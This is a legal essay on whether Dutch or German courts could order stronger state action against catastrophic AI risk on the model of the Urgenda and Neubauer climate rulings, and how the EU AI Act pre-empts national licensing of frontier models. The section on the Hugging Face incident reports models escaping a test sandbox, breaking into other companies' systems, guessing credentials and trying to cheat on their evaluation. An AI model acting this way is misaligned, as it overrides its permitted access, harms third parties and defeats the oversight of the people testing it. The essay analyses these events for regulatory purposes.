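# What Dutch and German courts can order on frontier AI under the EU AI Act and with developers abroad

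## The climate rulings and the EU rules for AI models

Climate litigation uses lawsuits to make governments or companies do more against global warming. Two of its best-known successes came in the Netherlands and Germany. On 20 December 2019, in Urgenda, the Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2019) upheld an order requiring the Dutch State to cut greenhouse gas emissions faster. In Neubauer, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court told parliament to amend the national climate statute (*Order of the First Senate of 24 March 2021*, 2021). Both courts applied fundamental rights to a danger that takes decades to unfold.

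Some lawyers want to bring the same kind of case over catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence. This is the risk that very capable AI systems cause deaths on a huge scale, for instance by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping human control. Two facts limit such a suit. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, governs the most capable models for the whole European Union, which narrows what a single member state may still do. The companies that build those models, often called frontier developers, are based mostly in the United States and China.

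### Urgenda

Urgenda is a Dutch foundation, and Dutch civil law lets a foundation sue on behalf of the people whose interests it defends. Urgenda asked the court to order the State to cut emissions from Dutch soil by 40%, or at least 25%, by the end of 2020 compared with 1990. In 2015, the District Court in The Hague ordered the 25% cut. The Court of Appeal confirmed the order in 2018, and the Supreme Court rejected the State's final appeal.

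The claim rested on the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), which protects the right to life in Article 2 and private and family life in Article 8. The European Court of Human Rights has held that these articles also impose positive obligations, so a state that knows of a "real and immediate risk" to people must take suitable steps against it. The State replied that climate change was too unspecific and too global a threat to create such a duty.

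The Supreme Court of the Netherlands disagreed. It held that "immediate" means that the risk threatens people directly, even if it will materialise only in the long term. The two articles can protect a whole population as well as named individuals, and the duty to take precautions exists even if the harm is not certain. A country that contributes little to a global problem must still do its share. The Court of Appeal had reasoned that otherwise every state could excuse itself by pointing to the others, and no court could ever offer a remedy.

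In Urgenda, all this established that the State had a duty to act, but not how much it had to cut emissions. That figure came from a 2007 scenario by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate change, in which developed countries cut emissions by 25–40% by 2020 to limit warming to two degrees. Climate conferences repeated that range for years. The Dutch government had aimed at 30% until 2011, then fell back to 20% as part of an EU-wide target and never explained why the lower figure was still responsible. The judges took the bottom of the range, 25%, as an absolute minimum. Their task was easier because the State did not dispute the danger or the urgency, though it did dispute that human rights obliged it to reach that particular figure.

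The order was also limited in form. A Dutch court may not order the legislature to pass a law with a particular content, because that choice is political and the law would bind people who took no part in the case. But a court may order the State to reach a goal and leave the means open, even where many of the possible measures need legislation. It may also declare that the State acts unlawfully by failing to legislate. A Dutch suit over AI would have to seek one of these two remedies.

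### Neubauer

The German case combined four constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act of 2019. The complainants included minors, people living on German islands or near the coast, and residents of Bangladesh and Nepal. Two environmental associations also complained as "advocates of nature", but the court dismissed their complaints because German constitutional law does not give associations standing in that role. The statute required a 55% cut in emissions from 1990 levels by 2030, with yearly amounts for each sector. For the years after 2030, it required only that the government set further amounts in 2025.

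The complainants relied mainly on the protective duty, the German counterpart of a positive obligation, which follows from the right to life and physical integrity in Article 2(2) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution. The Federal Constitutional Court accepted that this duty covers the risks of climate change and can extend to future generations. It found no breach, however, because the legislature has wide leeway in deciding how to protect people. A court can object if the state has taken no precautions, or if its precautions are plainly unsuitable or fall far short of their goal. The court found that a statute built on the Paris Agreement's target of limiting warming to well below two degrees, and preferably to 1.5, was sufficient.

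The complainants won instead on an argument about freedom, which the court's summary, *Constitutional complaints against the Federal Climate Change Act partially successful* (2021), sets out. Article 20a of the Basic Law obliges the state to protect the natural foundations of life, and this includes reaching climate neutrality. Germany can therefore emit only a limited further amount of carbon dioxide, and the statute allowed it to use up most of that amount by 2030. Because almost everything people do still causes emissions, staying within the limit after 2030 would require drastic restrictions on almost every kind of freedom. By permitting so much now, parliament was already encroaching on the complainants' future freedom.

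The court gave parliament until 31 December 2022 to regulate how the targets would continue after 2030, but prescribed no percentage and left the existing provisions in force. It also held that Article 20a requires the state to seek an international solution, and that Germany cannot excuse itself by pointing to emissions in other countries. It did not decide whether Germany owes a protective duty to people in Bangladesh and Nepal. Claimants from the 2021 case have since returned to the court to challenge three statutes, according to the Rhein-Zeitung's *Klimaschützer klagen in Karlsruhe gegen schwarz-rote Politik* (2026).

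### The same suit over AI

On the model of the climate rulings, a Dutch foundation or a group of German citizens would ask a court to find that the state violates the right to life by doing too little about catastrophic risk from AI, and to order it to do more. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) base the state's duty on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to delay measures against serious and irreversible harm. They argue that the right to life now includes this principle. The UN Human Rights Committee, for example, expects states to act on "reasonably foreseeable" threats to life, and in one case it considered sea-level rise ten to fifteen years ahead. The threat need not come from a person, so an AI system that nobody controls any longer would count. Private companies have no direct obligations under international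 human rights law, so Druzin, Boute and Ramsden place the duty on states and point to climate litigation as the model for enforcing it.

The argument is weakest on the scientific evidence, which was Urgenda's main strength. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that scientists disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. They cite expert warnings and a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This uncertainty need not defeat a claim, because both climate rulings allow for it. The lack of a benchmark is a harder problem. The IPCC worked out how much a country like the Netherlands must cut its emissions by a given year. Nobody has produced an equivalent target for AI, and without one a judge will struggle to decide how much action is enough.

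German claimants would also have difficulty using the freedom argument from Neubauer, which depended on a finite stock of permissible emissions and on a constitutional article about the natural foundations of life. AI has no obvious equivalent of that stock, and the article fits AI poorly. The claimants would probably have to rely instead on the state's duty to protect, the ground on which the climate complainants lost.

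Nobody appears to have brought such a suit against the Dutch or the German state by early December 2026, though a recent filing could have gone unreported. In the closest case, a coalition of advocacy groups including Public Citizen sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI in San Francisco in November 2026 and asked the court to prohibit them from developing or deploying further models (Australasian Lawyer, *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies*, 2026). That suit is against companies, under California's unfair competition law, so a victory would not settle what a state owes its residents.

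The Dutch and German AI cases concern other issues. The Amsterdam data company Icecat is suing OpenAI for €155 million and an order to stop using its databases (Quell, 2026, *Amsterdam company sues OpenAI over data sharing*). In Germany, the civil liberties group Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte is raising money for a constitutional complaint against plans to let the police match faces with AI (Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, 2026, *Beide Klagen 2027 ermöglichen!*).

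### How EU law binds a national court

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state without a national statute. For example, a Dutch tourist who makes a call in Berlin normally pays no roaming surcharge because an EU regulation forbids it, and the Dutch parliament did not have to pass a law for that rule to apply. A directive, the other main type of EU legislation, sets a result and leaves each country to write the rules that achieve it.

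A national court must not apply national law that conflicts with EU law. The Court of Justice of the EU established this rule, called primacy, in Costa v ENEL (1964). For example, if the Dutch parliament brought back the roaming surcharges that EU law bans, a Dutch judge deciding a dispute over a phone bill would have to ignore the new statute. Primacy also limits what courts can order, since a court cannot oblige the state to adopt a measure that EU law forbids.

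Whether a stricter national rule conflicts with EU law depends on how much the EU rule leaves open. Under minimum harmonisation, the EU rule sets a minimum that member states may exceed. The Working Time Directive guarantees employees four weeks of paid holiday a year, and France gives them five. Under maximum harmonisation, member states may not make the rule stricter or looser. The Consumer Rights Directive gives someone who buys shoes online fourteen days to change their mind, and member states may not shorten or extend that period. A directive or regulation can use either kind of harmonisation, or both.

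The distinction is close to decisive for a suit modelled on Urgenda. That ruling required the State to do more than meet its EU target, which is possible only if the EU rule sets only a minimum. Where EU law sets both a minimum and a maximum level of protection, a member state cannot lawfully do more on that point, however dangerous the activity.

### Chapter V of the AI Act

The Act covers more than frontier AI, including facial recognition and software that sorts job applications. Chapter V sets the rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and serve as the basis for many products, like the models behind chatbots. The European Commission, the EU's executive, says one reason for a common law is that differing national responses could fragment the internal market.

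The duties in Chapter V fall on the provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. The company's nationality does not matter, so a Californian company that offers its model to customers in Rotterdam is a provider. The Act does not cover research and development before a model reaches the market, or AI systems built exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

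All providers must document their models, give technical information to the companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training content. These rules are somewhat lighter for open-source models. Stricter duties apply to models with systemic risk, essentially the most capable ones. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (elementary calculations). A provider can ask the Commission to set this presumption aside for a model that is not among the most advanced. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, and can change the threshold as technology changes.

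The provider of a systemic-risk model has four main duties:

- to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods;
- to assess and mitigate the systemic risks;
- to report serious incidents;
- to keep both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on secure.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025. They specify the results providers must achieve and leave most of the technical detail to a voluntary code of practice. Independent experts drew up the code with nearly 1,000 participants, and providers can follow it to show that they comply. The Commission's AI Office, not national authorities, supervises compliance. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI in November 2025, partly to gain time for the rules on high-risk AI systems, a separate category from systemic-risk models. The Omnibus amended the Act in 2026.

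Druzin and colleagues write that the Act does not directly confront the risk of human extinction. The European Commission, however, lists among its examples of systemic risk that a powerful model could enable biological or nuclear attacks or escape human control. On that reading, these duties cover the danger the claimants fear, which makes it harder to argue that member states are still free to set their own rules. But Chapter V does not require a licence before release, whereas Druzin and colleagues would keep AI products off the market until developers understand their potential harms. A claimant who wanted such a rule from the Dutch or German state would be asking for something the Union's legislature did not enact.

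### Where the developers are

All five defendants in the San Francisco case are American companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, and Google and Meta have theirs a short drive south. Google's main AI laboratory outside the United States is in London, which is also outside the EU. The strongest competition comes from China, where DeepSeek and Alibaba, the maker of the Qwen models, are both based in Hangzhou.

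The EU has a few AI developers of its own. Mistral, in Paris, trains large language models like the American and Chinese ones and comes closest to being a European frontier developer, though its models trail the leaders. Black Forest Labs, in Freiburg, is known for models that generate and edit images, which play little part in the catastrophe scenarios described above. Germany therefore has no developer at the frontier of general capability, and the Netherlands has no company comparable to Mistral. Urgenda's order concerned emissions from Dutch soil, which the State could reduce by regulating domestic power stations, farms and traffic. By contrast, very little frontier AI development takes place on Dutch or German soil for either state to regulate.

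What can a national court still order if the EU has already written the rules for these models and nearly all the companies that build them are outside the EU?

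## How the AI Act displaces national rules

Suppose the Dutch parliament passes a statute that requires a licence to offer a general-purpose AI model in the Netherlands if training the model took more than 10^26 floating-point operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk. A Dutch authority grants the licence only if the company shows that the model will not help anyone build a biological weapon and will stay under human control.

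Druzin and colleagues want something close to this, and it would be an obvious way for the State to comply with an order modelled on Urgenda. But EU law very probably rules it out, and an order that leaves the choice of means to the State is much less useful if the State cannot use the most direct one.

### Where the Union's power comes from

The Union can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and it shares most of its powers with the member states. In a shared area, Article 2(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) lets member states regulate only to the extent that the Union has not, a limit lawyers call pre-emption. Member states regain the power to regulate if the Union withdraws its rules.

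The EU treaties do not mention AI. The Union based the AI Act mainly on Article 114 TFEU, which allows it to harmonise national laws for the sake of the internal market. Marušić, in *The Role of Article 114 TFEU in Balancing Fundamental Rights*, calls this a functional power because it is not tied to a particular subject and can cover almost anything with a link to the market. In its first Tobacco Advertising judgment (2000), the Court of Justice accepted that the Union may also use this power against trade barriers that do not yet exist, provided they are likely to arise and the measure aims to prevent them.

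Recital 3 of the Act, part of its preamble, notes that some member states had already explored rules of their own and that diverging rules could fragment the market. The Union's power to pass the Act therefore rests partly on preventing laws like the Dutch licence. Marušić reports doubts about whether a power to regulate the internal market can support a law that reaches so far into privacy and non-discrimination, but a Dutch or German judge cannot declare the Act invalid and would have to refer such doubts to the Court of Justice.

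The Act has a second legal basis, Article 16 TFEU, on personal data. The official text limits that basis to a few rules on law enforcement, such as those on facial recognition (*Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, reprinted with an introduction by Smuha, 2025). The rules on models rest on Article 114 alone.

The 2026 amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, also rests on Article 114 alone. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment postpones the duties for high-risk systems, bans systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material, and reduces paperwork for smaller companies. None of these changes returns any power over models to member states.

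### The test in three steps

The Act contains no explicit test for when it displaces national laws, but the treaty rule and the Act's text lead to three questions. Does the national measure fall within the Act's scope? Has the Act settled the point that the measure regulates? If so, does the Act expressly allow national rules on that point?

Article 1 lists harmonised rules for placing AI systems on the market, putting them into service and using them. It separately lists harmonised rules "for the placing on the market of general-purpose AI models". A company places a model on the market when it first makes it available in the Union, whether as a download or as an online service. The Dutch licence controls that step, so it falls within the scope of these rules.

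The licence's purpose doesn't put it outside the Act's scope either. Recital 9 leaves in place national laws that pursue other legitimate aims and are not specific to AI, such as labour law and laws protecting minors. The licence is specific to AI, and it protects health and safety, which is one of the Act's own aims.

It is harder to say whether the Act has settled the point, because Chapter V does not mention licences. This omission much more plausibly means that lawmakers decided against further regulation than that they left the matter open. A provider whose model reaches the Act's compute threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but does not have to wait for permission. The lawmakers thus considered how the authorities should learn of a powerful new model, and they chose notification. Under the Dutch statute, a company that met every duty in Chapter V could sell its model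 in Belgium but not in the Netherlands, which is the kind of fragmentation that recital 3 describes.

A milder Dutch version, in which the authority checks only whether the provider meets the Act's own requirements, would probably fail as well. Agrati (2025), in *Dopo il Senato, anche la Camera approva, con ulteriori modifiche*, recalls the Variola judgment of 1973, under which member states may not re-enact the rules of an EU regulation as national law. They may adopt implementing measures only if these leave the regulation directly applicable, do not disguise its European origin and stay within any discretion it gives them. The Act gives member states no discretion to decide which models may enter the market.

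The last step is to check whether the Act expressly permits the national rule. Article 2 lets member states adopt rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers, and Article 5 lets them restrict remote biometric identification more tightly. Chapter V has no comparable clause for general-purpose AI models, so the Dutch licence fails the test.

*Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, a 2026 article in the *Common Market Law Review*, treats this displacement of national law as the Act's primary effect. It argues that the Act occupies "virtually the entire policy space of AI systems" but puts substantive duties on only a fraction of them. An ordinary spam filter, for example, is subject to almost no duties under the Act, yet on this view a member state may not add any of its own, so the Act deregulates far more than it regulates. The article argues that public debate concentrates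 on the detailed requirements and overlooks the Act's main purpose, which is to stop national rules from splitting the market. It does not object to harmonisation itself.

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) noticed the same imbalance in the Commission's first draft. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, they pointed out that EU product laws do not normally harmonise areas in which they impose no requirements. They concluded that the draft nevertheless fully harmonised the marketing of all AI systems, including those on which it imposed no duties. They were less sure whether it also harmonised national rules on how people use AI, because earlier product laws of this type had never put obligations on users after installation.

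Frontier models are unusual because they belong to the small part of the field that the Act regulates. A claimant who wants a licence would therefore have to argue that the Union's rules are too weak, rather than that the Union took over the subject and left it unregulated. That argument is harder to make in law, because a court can read the Union's choice from the duties it imposed and does not have to infer it from an absence of rules.

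### Does recital 1 cover models?

The Act's broadest statement of pre-emption is in recital 1, which says that the Act prevents member states from restricting the development, marketing and use of AI systems "unless explicitly authorised by this Regulation". Someone defending the Dutch licence could object that this is only a recital and that it mentions only systems.

Both objections have some force. Recitals explain why lawmakers adopted a law and help courts interpret it, but they are not binding. The Court of Justice held in Nilsson (1998) that recitals cannot justify departing from a law's provisions. Many EU product laws ban national obstacles in a binding article, but the AI Act has no such article. The Machinery Regulation's article on free movement, for instance, bars member states from keeping compliant machines off the market for reasons that the regulation covers.

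The wording also matters because the Act distinguishes models from systems. ChatGPT is a system, with an interface and a set of functions, that runs on one of OpenAI's models. Recital 97 states that models are essential components of AI systems but are not AI systems on their own. Read literally, recital 1 mentions AI systems but not the models that the Dutch authority would license.

However, the Act's history explains the gap. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius quote nearly the same sentence from the 2021 draft, which had no rules on general-purpose models. Smuha recounts that lawmakers added those rules after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. Apparently nobody adapted the recital to the new chapter. In any case, a licence requirement for models would also restrict systems, since a company that may not offer a model in the Netherlands can hardly offer a chatbot that depends on it.

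The objections also have less effect than they seem to. A court that ignored recital 1 altogether would still have to apply Article 1, which is binding and does mention models. It could no longer presume that everything not expressly authorised is forbidden, so it would have to ask, point by point, what the Act has settled.

A defender of the licence could cite Protocol No 25 on the exercise of shared competence, which is annexed to the treaties and is binding. It provides that when the Union acts in a shared area, it takes over only the "elements governed by the Union act in question". The defender could then argue that Chapter V governs documentation, testing, reporting and security, while authorisation is a separate element that remains with the member states.

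Tobacco companies made a similar argument in Philip Morris (2016), claiming that an EU directive unlawfully let member states adopt stricter rules, such as plain packaging, on matters it had harmonised. The Court of Justice avoided the problem by reading the directive as harmonising only some aspects of packaging and leaving the others to the states. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius show that this reading relied heavily on the directive's text, which stated that it covered "certain aspects" of labelling and packaging, referred repeatedly to aspects it did not regulate, and contained a clause that let states go further. They found no equivalent for the draft AI Act as a whole, and Chapter V of the final Act has none for models.

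The licence also concerns the placing of models on the market, which Article 1 harmonises. It would be odd to treat the Act as governing the conditions for entering the market but not the most important one, the licence itself.

Burelli (2025), in *Ancora sul "ddl intelligenza artificiale"*, argues that the Act's harmonisation is neither strictly minimum nor strictly maximum. The choice of a regulation suggests maximum harmonisation, she writes, but the Act is not very prescriptive and leaves member states room in several places. If she is right, national rules that affect models without deciding who may sell them are more likely to be compatible with the Act. Companies could still challenge such rules under the treaty's free movement provisions, and the state would then have to show that the restrictions are justified and proportionate.

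As of early December 2026, the Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on how far Chapter V displaces national law. A Dutch district court unsure of the answer could refer the question to it for a preliminary ruling, and the Dutch Supreme Court, as the court of last instance, would normally have to.

### Notification and the Italian bill

Member states usually learn what the Commission thinks of a draft before it becomes law, because Directive 2015/1535 requires them to send the Commission their draft technical rules, including rules aimed at online services, and wait three months before adopting them. If the Commission or another member state responds with a detailed opinion, a formal warning that the draft may obstruct the internal market, the total wait increases to four months for rules on services and six months for most rules on products. The directive makes an exception for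 urgent measures against serious and unforeseeable dangers to public health or safety.

The Dutch licence would almost certainly need notification, because companies offer their largest models mainly as online services. States also notify much milder texts. For example, the European Commission's *Notification of a draft text from a Member State* (2026) records that Italy notified guidelines on how its public administration should adopt AI.

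In CIA Security (1996), the Court of Justice held that national courts must not apply a rule that the state failed to notify, and that individuals can rely on that failure. CIA Security, a Belgian company, had sold an alarm system without the approval that Belgian law required, and competitors said that the system did not meet the Belgian rules. In Unilever Italia (2000), the Court extended the holding to rules that a state notifies but adopts before the waiting period is over.

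An AI company could use the same defence. If the Netherlands skipped notification and then fined OpenAI for operating without a licence, the judge would have to set the statute aside, whether or not the AI Act pre-empts it. A Dutch court order to protect the population better would not excuse the failure to notify. A court that gives the State a deadline for new legislation must therefore allow at least three months for notification, and more if the Commission objects.

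Italy's experience suggests that the Commission would object. According to Agrati, the Italian government notified its AI bill on 2 August 2024, one day after the AI Act entered into force, and the Commission replied with a detailed opinion on 4 November. The Commission objected to a rule requiring AI-generated broadcasts to display a visible marking with the acronym "IA" (Italian for AI) at the beginning and end. The AI Act already requires providers to make AI-generated content detectable and, in certain cases, requires users to disclose it, but it does not prescribe an acronym or its position. The Commission also objected to a preference in public procurement for suppliers that keep "critical data" in data centres in Italy.

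Accounts of the opinion differ on how much further it went. Agrati and Burelli, who both rely on an annex to the Italian parliamentary record, describe objections to these two articles only. The law firm Hogan Lovells reports in *AI Legislation* that the Commission also criticised the bill's own definition of AI models and asked Italy to remove limits on the learned professions' use of AI systems that were not high-risk. This last request matters most for the pre-emption test. The AI Act imposes few or no duties on such systems, so the Commission was objecting to national rules in an area that the Union had barely regulated. That closely fits the thesis of *Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*.

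Italy largely gave way. The Senate deleted the labelling article, replaced the bill's definition of AI models with a reference to the AI Act, and made the preference for Italian data centres optional. The resulting statute, Law No. 132/2025, entered into force on 10 October 2025. The law firm Baker Botts notes in *Italy's AI Law* that Article 3(5) of the statute rules out obligations that exceed those under EU law, and traces this limit to the Commission's scrutiny. However, another firm, ADVANT Nctm, finds in *Italy has its law on artificial intelligence* that some of the critical issues remain in the final text.

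A detailed opinion is not a judgment, and Italy never tested the Commission's view in court. The Italian bill also dealt mostly with the use of AI and barely with the release of frontier models. Still, the Commission can bring infringement proceedings against a member state, and it supervises the providers that would need a Dutch licence. It objected even to a rule about an acronym on television screens, so it would be very unlikely to accept a national authority that could keep GPT-6.2 Astra out of the Netherlands.

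### The exits in Article 114

Article 114 TFEU lets a member state depart from harmonised rules in some situations. Paragraphs 4 to 10 set out the procedure, and four of them offer a possible basis for doing so.

| Paragraph | What the state may do | Conditions | Use for the Dutch licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Keep an existing national law | A major need under Article 36 TFEU, or protection of the environment or the working environment | None, because the statute is new |
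| 5 | Introduce a new national law | New scientific evidence on the environment or working environment, and a problem specific to that state that arose after harmonisation | Very unlikely to succeed |
| 8 | Raise a specific public health problem with the Commission | The subject already has harmonised rules | Could lead to an EU proposal, but gives no power to legislate |
| 10 | Take provisional measures | The EU law itself contains a safeguard clause, with Union control | None, because the Act gives states no such clause for models |

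Paragraph 4 would suit catastrophic risk best, since the needs listed in Article 36 include public security and the protection of human life and health. But it only protects national laws that already existed when the Union adopted the harmonising measure. The Union adopted the AI Act in June 2024, and neither the Netherlands nor Germany had a licensing law for frontier models then. Using the Omnibus of July 2026 as the cut-off instead would help only a state that had passed such a law in the meantime.

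New laws come under paragraph 5, which has a much shorter list of permitted grounds that omits public security and human health. The state must present new scientific evidence about the environment or the working environment. Most of the evidence an AI claimant would bring is of another kind, such as tests showing that a model can guide a novice through producing a pathogen or that it deceives its supervisors. Arguing that a pandemic would also reach workplaces, or that a catastrophe would damage nature, would bring almost every danger to people under paragraph 5 and defeat the purpose of distinguishing it from paragraph 4.

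The problem must also be specific to the member state. Austria failed this condition when it asked the Commission to let the province of Upper Austria ban genetically modified crops. Austria cited the province's many small and organic farms, but the Commission replied that other regions have such farms too. The Court of Justice upheld the refusal in 2007 and confirmed that a state must meet all the conditions of the paragraph.

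The Netherlands did somewhat better with a stricter soot limit for new diesel cars, which it notified in 2005. The Commission rejected the limit because it saw no specifically Dutch problem with air quality, but the Court annulled that decision in 2008 because the Commission had not dealt properly with the Dutch data. A densely populated country with heavy traffic can measure its air pollution and compare it with pollution elsewhere. A specifically national problem would be harder to show for a frontier model, which is the same product throughout the EU.

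The best Dutch argument might be the risk of flooding. About a quarter of the country lies below sea level and depends on dykes, pumps and storm barriers, so a model that made cyberattacks on these much easier would threaten the Netherlands more than most other member states. A flood would also be an environmental disaster in the ordinary sense. But the evidence would support better security for the pumping stations more readily than requiring a licence for every large model, and the Commission would probably say so.

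If the State applied anyway, the Commission would have six months to decide. It would check whether the statute is arbitrary discrimination, a disguised restriction on trade or an obstacle to the internal market. If it didn't decide in time, the statute would be deemed approved under the treaty. The Commission could take up to six more months if the matter were complex, but only "in the absence of danger for human health". In a case about catastrophic risk, it would therefore have to deny the danger on which the application is based to get the extra time.

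Approval would have effects beyond the Netherlands, because the Commission would then have to examine immediately whether to adapt the EU rules. The Commission or any other member state could take a state that misused the procedure directly to the Court of Justice.

### Why climate law allowed more

The climate claimants did not need any of these exceptions, because the Union adopted its emissions trading system and its national emission targets for 2020 under the environmental title of the treaties, today Article 192 TFEU. Under Article 193 TFEU, measures adopted on that basis do not prevent any member state from "maintaining or introducing more stringent protective measures". The state must notify the Commission of its measures, and they must comply with the treaties, including the rules on free movement. It does not need the Commission's approval, and it does not have to show new scientific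 evidence or a problem specific to that state.

This displacement of national rules is the main legal difference between the climate rulings and a suit over frontier AI. EU law allowed the order in Urgenda to go beyond the EU target. After Neubauer, Germany could likewise set climate targets as strict as its constitution required, because the European targets were minimum requirements.

In Urgenda, the global nature of climate change did not excuse the Dutch State, and an AI claimant could rely on that to argue that the State has a duty to protect its residents. But if the State then asks the European Commission under Article 114 for permission to act alone, the Commission has a reason to refuse, because every member state faces the same danger.

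## What the AI Act leaves to the member states

The Dutch licence fails because the AI Act has already settled who may place a model on the market. But the Act does not cover national security and defence, research and testing before a model's release, or some models that a company uses only in-house. A claimant could ask the State to act in one of these areas instead.

When an EU law excludes a matter, the Union may have wanted either to leave it to member states or to keep it unregulated. In Volksbank România (2012), the Court of Justice considered a directive that set maximum rules for consumer credit but excluded loans secured on real estate. Romania applied the rules to those loans, and the Court allowed it because the directive banned diverging national rules only within its own scope. The ruling supports member states that want to regulate matters the AI Act excludes, but the directive's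 preamble had expressly let them extend its rules, and the AI Act contains no similar statement. Whether they may regulate an excluded matter therefore depends largely on why the Act excludes it.

### National security and defence

Under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union (TEU), national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". Article 2(3) of the AI Act accordingly does not affect the states' powers over national security. It also excludes purely military systems, so the Netherlands can decide for itself how its army uses AI.

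In La Quadrature du Net (2020), the Court of Justice held that a state cannot escape EU law merely by invoking national security, so passing the licence again as a national security law would not be enough on its own. The Court described national security as protection against activities that could seriously destabilise a country or directly threaten its population, and a catastrophe caused by AI would certainly qualify as such a threat. But the case concerned French and Belgian laws that made telecoms companies retain data about their customers' communications. The Court held that the EU directive on privacy in communications covered what the states made the companies do, and that only the states' own activities fell outside it.

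By the same reasoning, a Dutch intelligence agency may test GPT-6.2 Astra for its ability to help build weapons, but a requirement that OpenAI obtain a licence remains subject to EU law. The State could reply that the AI Act's clause is broader than the one in the privacy directive, since it protects the states' "competences" and not just their activities. That argument has some merit but would probably fail, because accepting it would let any member state opt out of Chapter V by calling its own rules a security measure.

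### The Hugging Face incident

The exclusion for testing became a practical problem in July 2026. OpenAI was testing several models' cybersecurity skills in an environment meant to keep them off the internet, but the models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face had already reported that an autonomous AI agent was responsible, but did not know which model powered it. The agent had carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the models were trying to cheat on their own evaluation.

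OpenAI later published a technical report on the incident. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) highlights the report's finding that the model with the broadest confirmed role was a research model OpenAI used only internally. Anthropic disclosed similar incidents, and Google said that a Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test, partly by guessing credentials (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

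A model can do damage before its developer sells it, or even if the developer never intends to sell it, but the Act's rules centre on the moment when a product enters the market.

### Testing before release

Article 2(8) excludes from the Act research, testing and development that take place before a model or system is placed on the market or put into service. Recital 25 explains that the Act should support innovation and respect scientific freedom. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. A model that escapes from a closed test environment hardly fits that definition, even though it ends up in the real world.

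The Commission nevertheless believes it has the authority to act. It told Soares that providers of advanced models must deal with systemic risks "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with the main training run. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel whom Soares interviewed, sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to models still in testing, because the Act is product legislation.

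*Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) helps reconcile these positions by separating whether the Act covers a model from what the provider of a covered model must do before release. Article 55 requires providers of systemic-risk models to mitigate risks that stem from a model's development as well as from its sale and use. These duties can therefore apply to the testing phase of a model that later reaches the EU market, but may not apply at all if the model never does.

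*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the Act required a report on the Hugging Face incident but may not require one for future incidents. It is also unclear how serious an incident must be to require a report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI filed no formal report on an earlier escape, in which its models interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Commission may soon have to take a position on some of these questions, since it could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027 (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*).

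### Models used only inside a company

A company may also use its best model only internally, for example to write code or to help train the next model. The Act applies to AI systems that a provider puts into service, including for its own use in the Union. For general-purpose models, Article 2 refers only to placing them on the market, and their definition excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

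Pistillo argues that the Act still covers many internal models. A model can do little by itself, so a developer normally builds it into a system with tools and permissions. Under recital 97, a provider that builds its model into its own system and puts that system into service counts as having placed the model on the market. The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission's guidelines also list using a model for internal processes as an example of placing it on the market.

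Under the same recital, however, the duties do not apply if the company uses the model purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and nobody's rights are affected. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* therefore concludes that the Act generally does not apply to purely internal use. A model that helps to build its successor might count as essential to a future product. One that breaks into another company's servers may well affect people's rights, but it would be strange if the Act applied to a model only once it had done harm.

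Article 2(6) separately exempts models and systems developed and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo interprets this exemption by analogy with EU chemicals law, which distinguishes small-scale scientific experiments under controlled conditions from research that serves product development. On this view, the exemption would cover a model trained to study deception in the laboratory but not one that improves its developer's training methods. Pistillo concedes that the analogy is imperfect, since some purely scientific projects are enormous, and treats the Act's application to internal use as an open question.

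The greatest difficulty with OpenAI's research model is where it was used. If only staff in California used it, OpenAI did not put it into service in the Union. The argument that it did would be stronger if employees in its European offices had access to the model or used its output.

### Would a national rule fill the gap?

A Dutch law might require anyone testing very large models in the Netherlands to isolate the test environment, monitor it continuously and report any escape. If Chapter V already governs the risks of testing models intended for the EU market, as the Commission's broad reading implies, this law would face the same problem as the licence. If the Act applies to those models only from release, the Netherlands can intervene during testing but the Commission cannot.

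For models that stay in-house and outside the Act, the national rule would probably survive a legal challenge, because it would not affect the placing of models on the market. A company could object that recital 1 also bars national restrictions on "development" and that recital 25 protects research. But recitals are not binding, and a duty to keep a dangerous experiment contained restricts science no more than safety rules for virus laboratories do.

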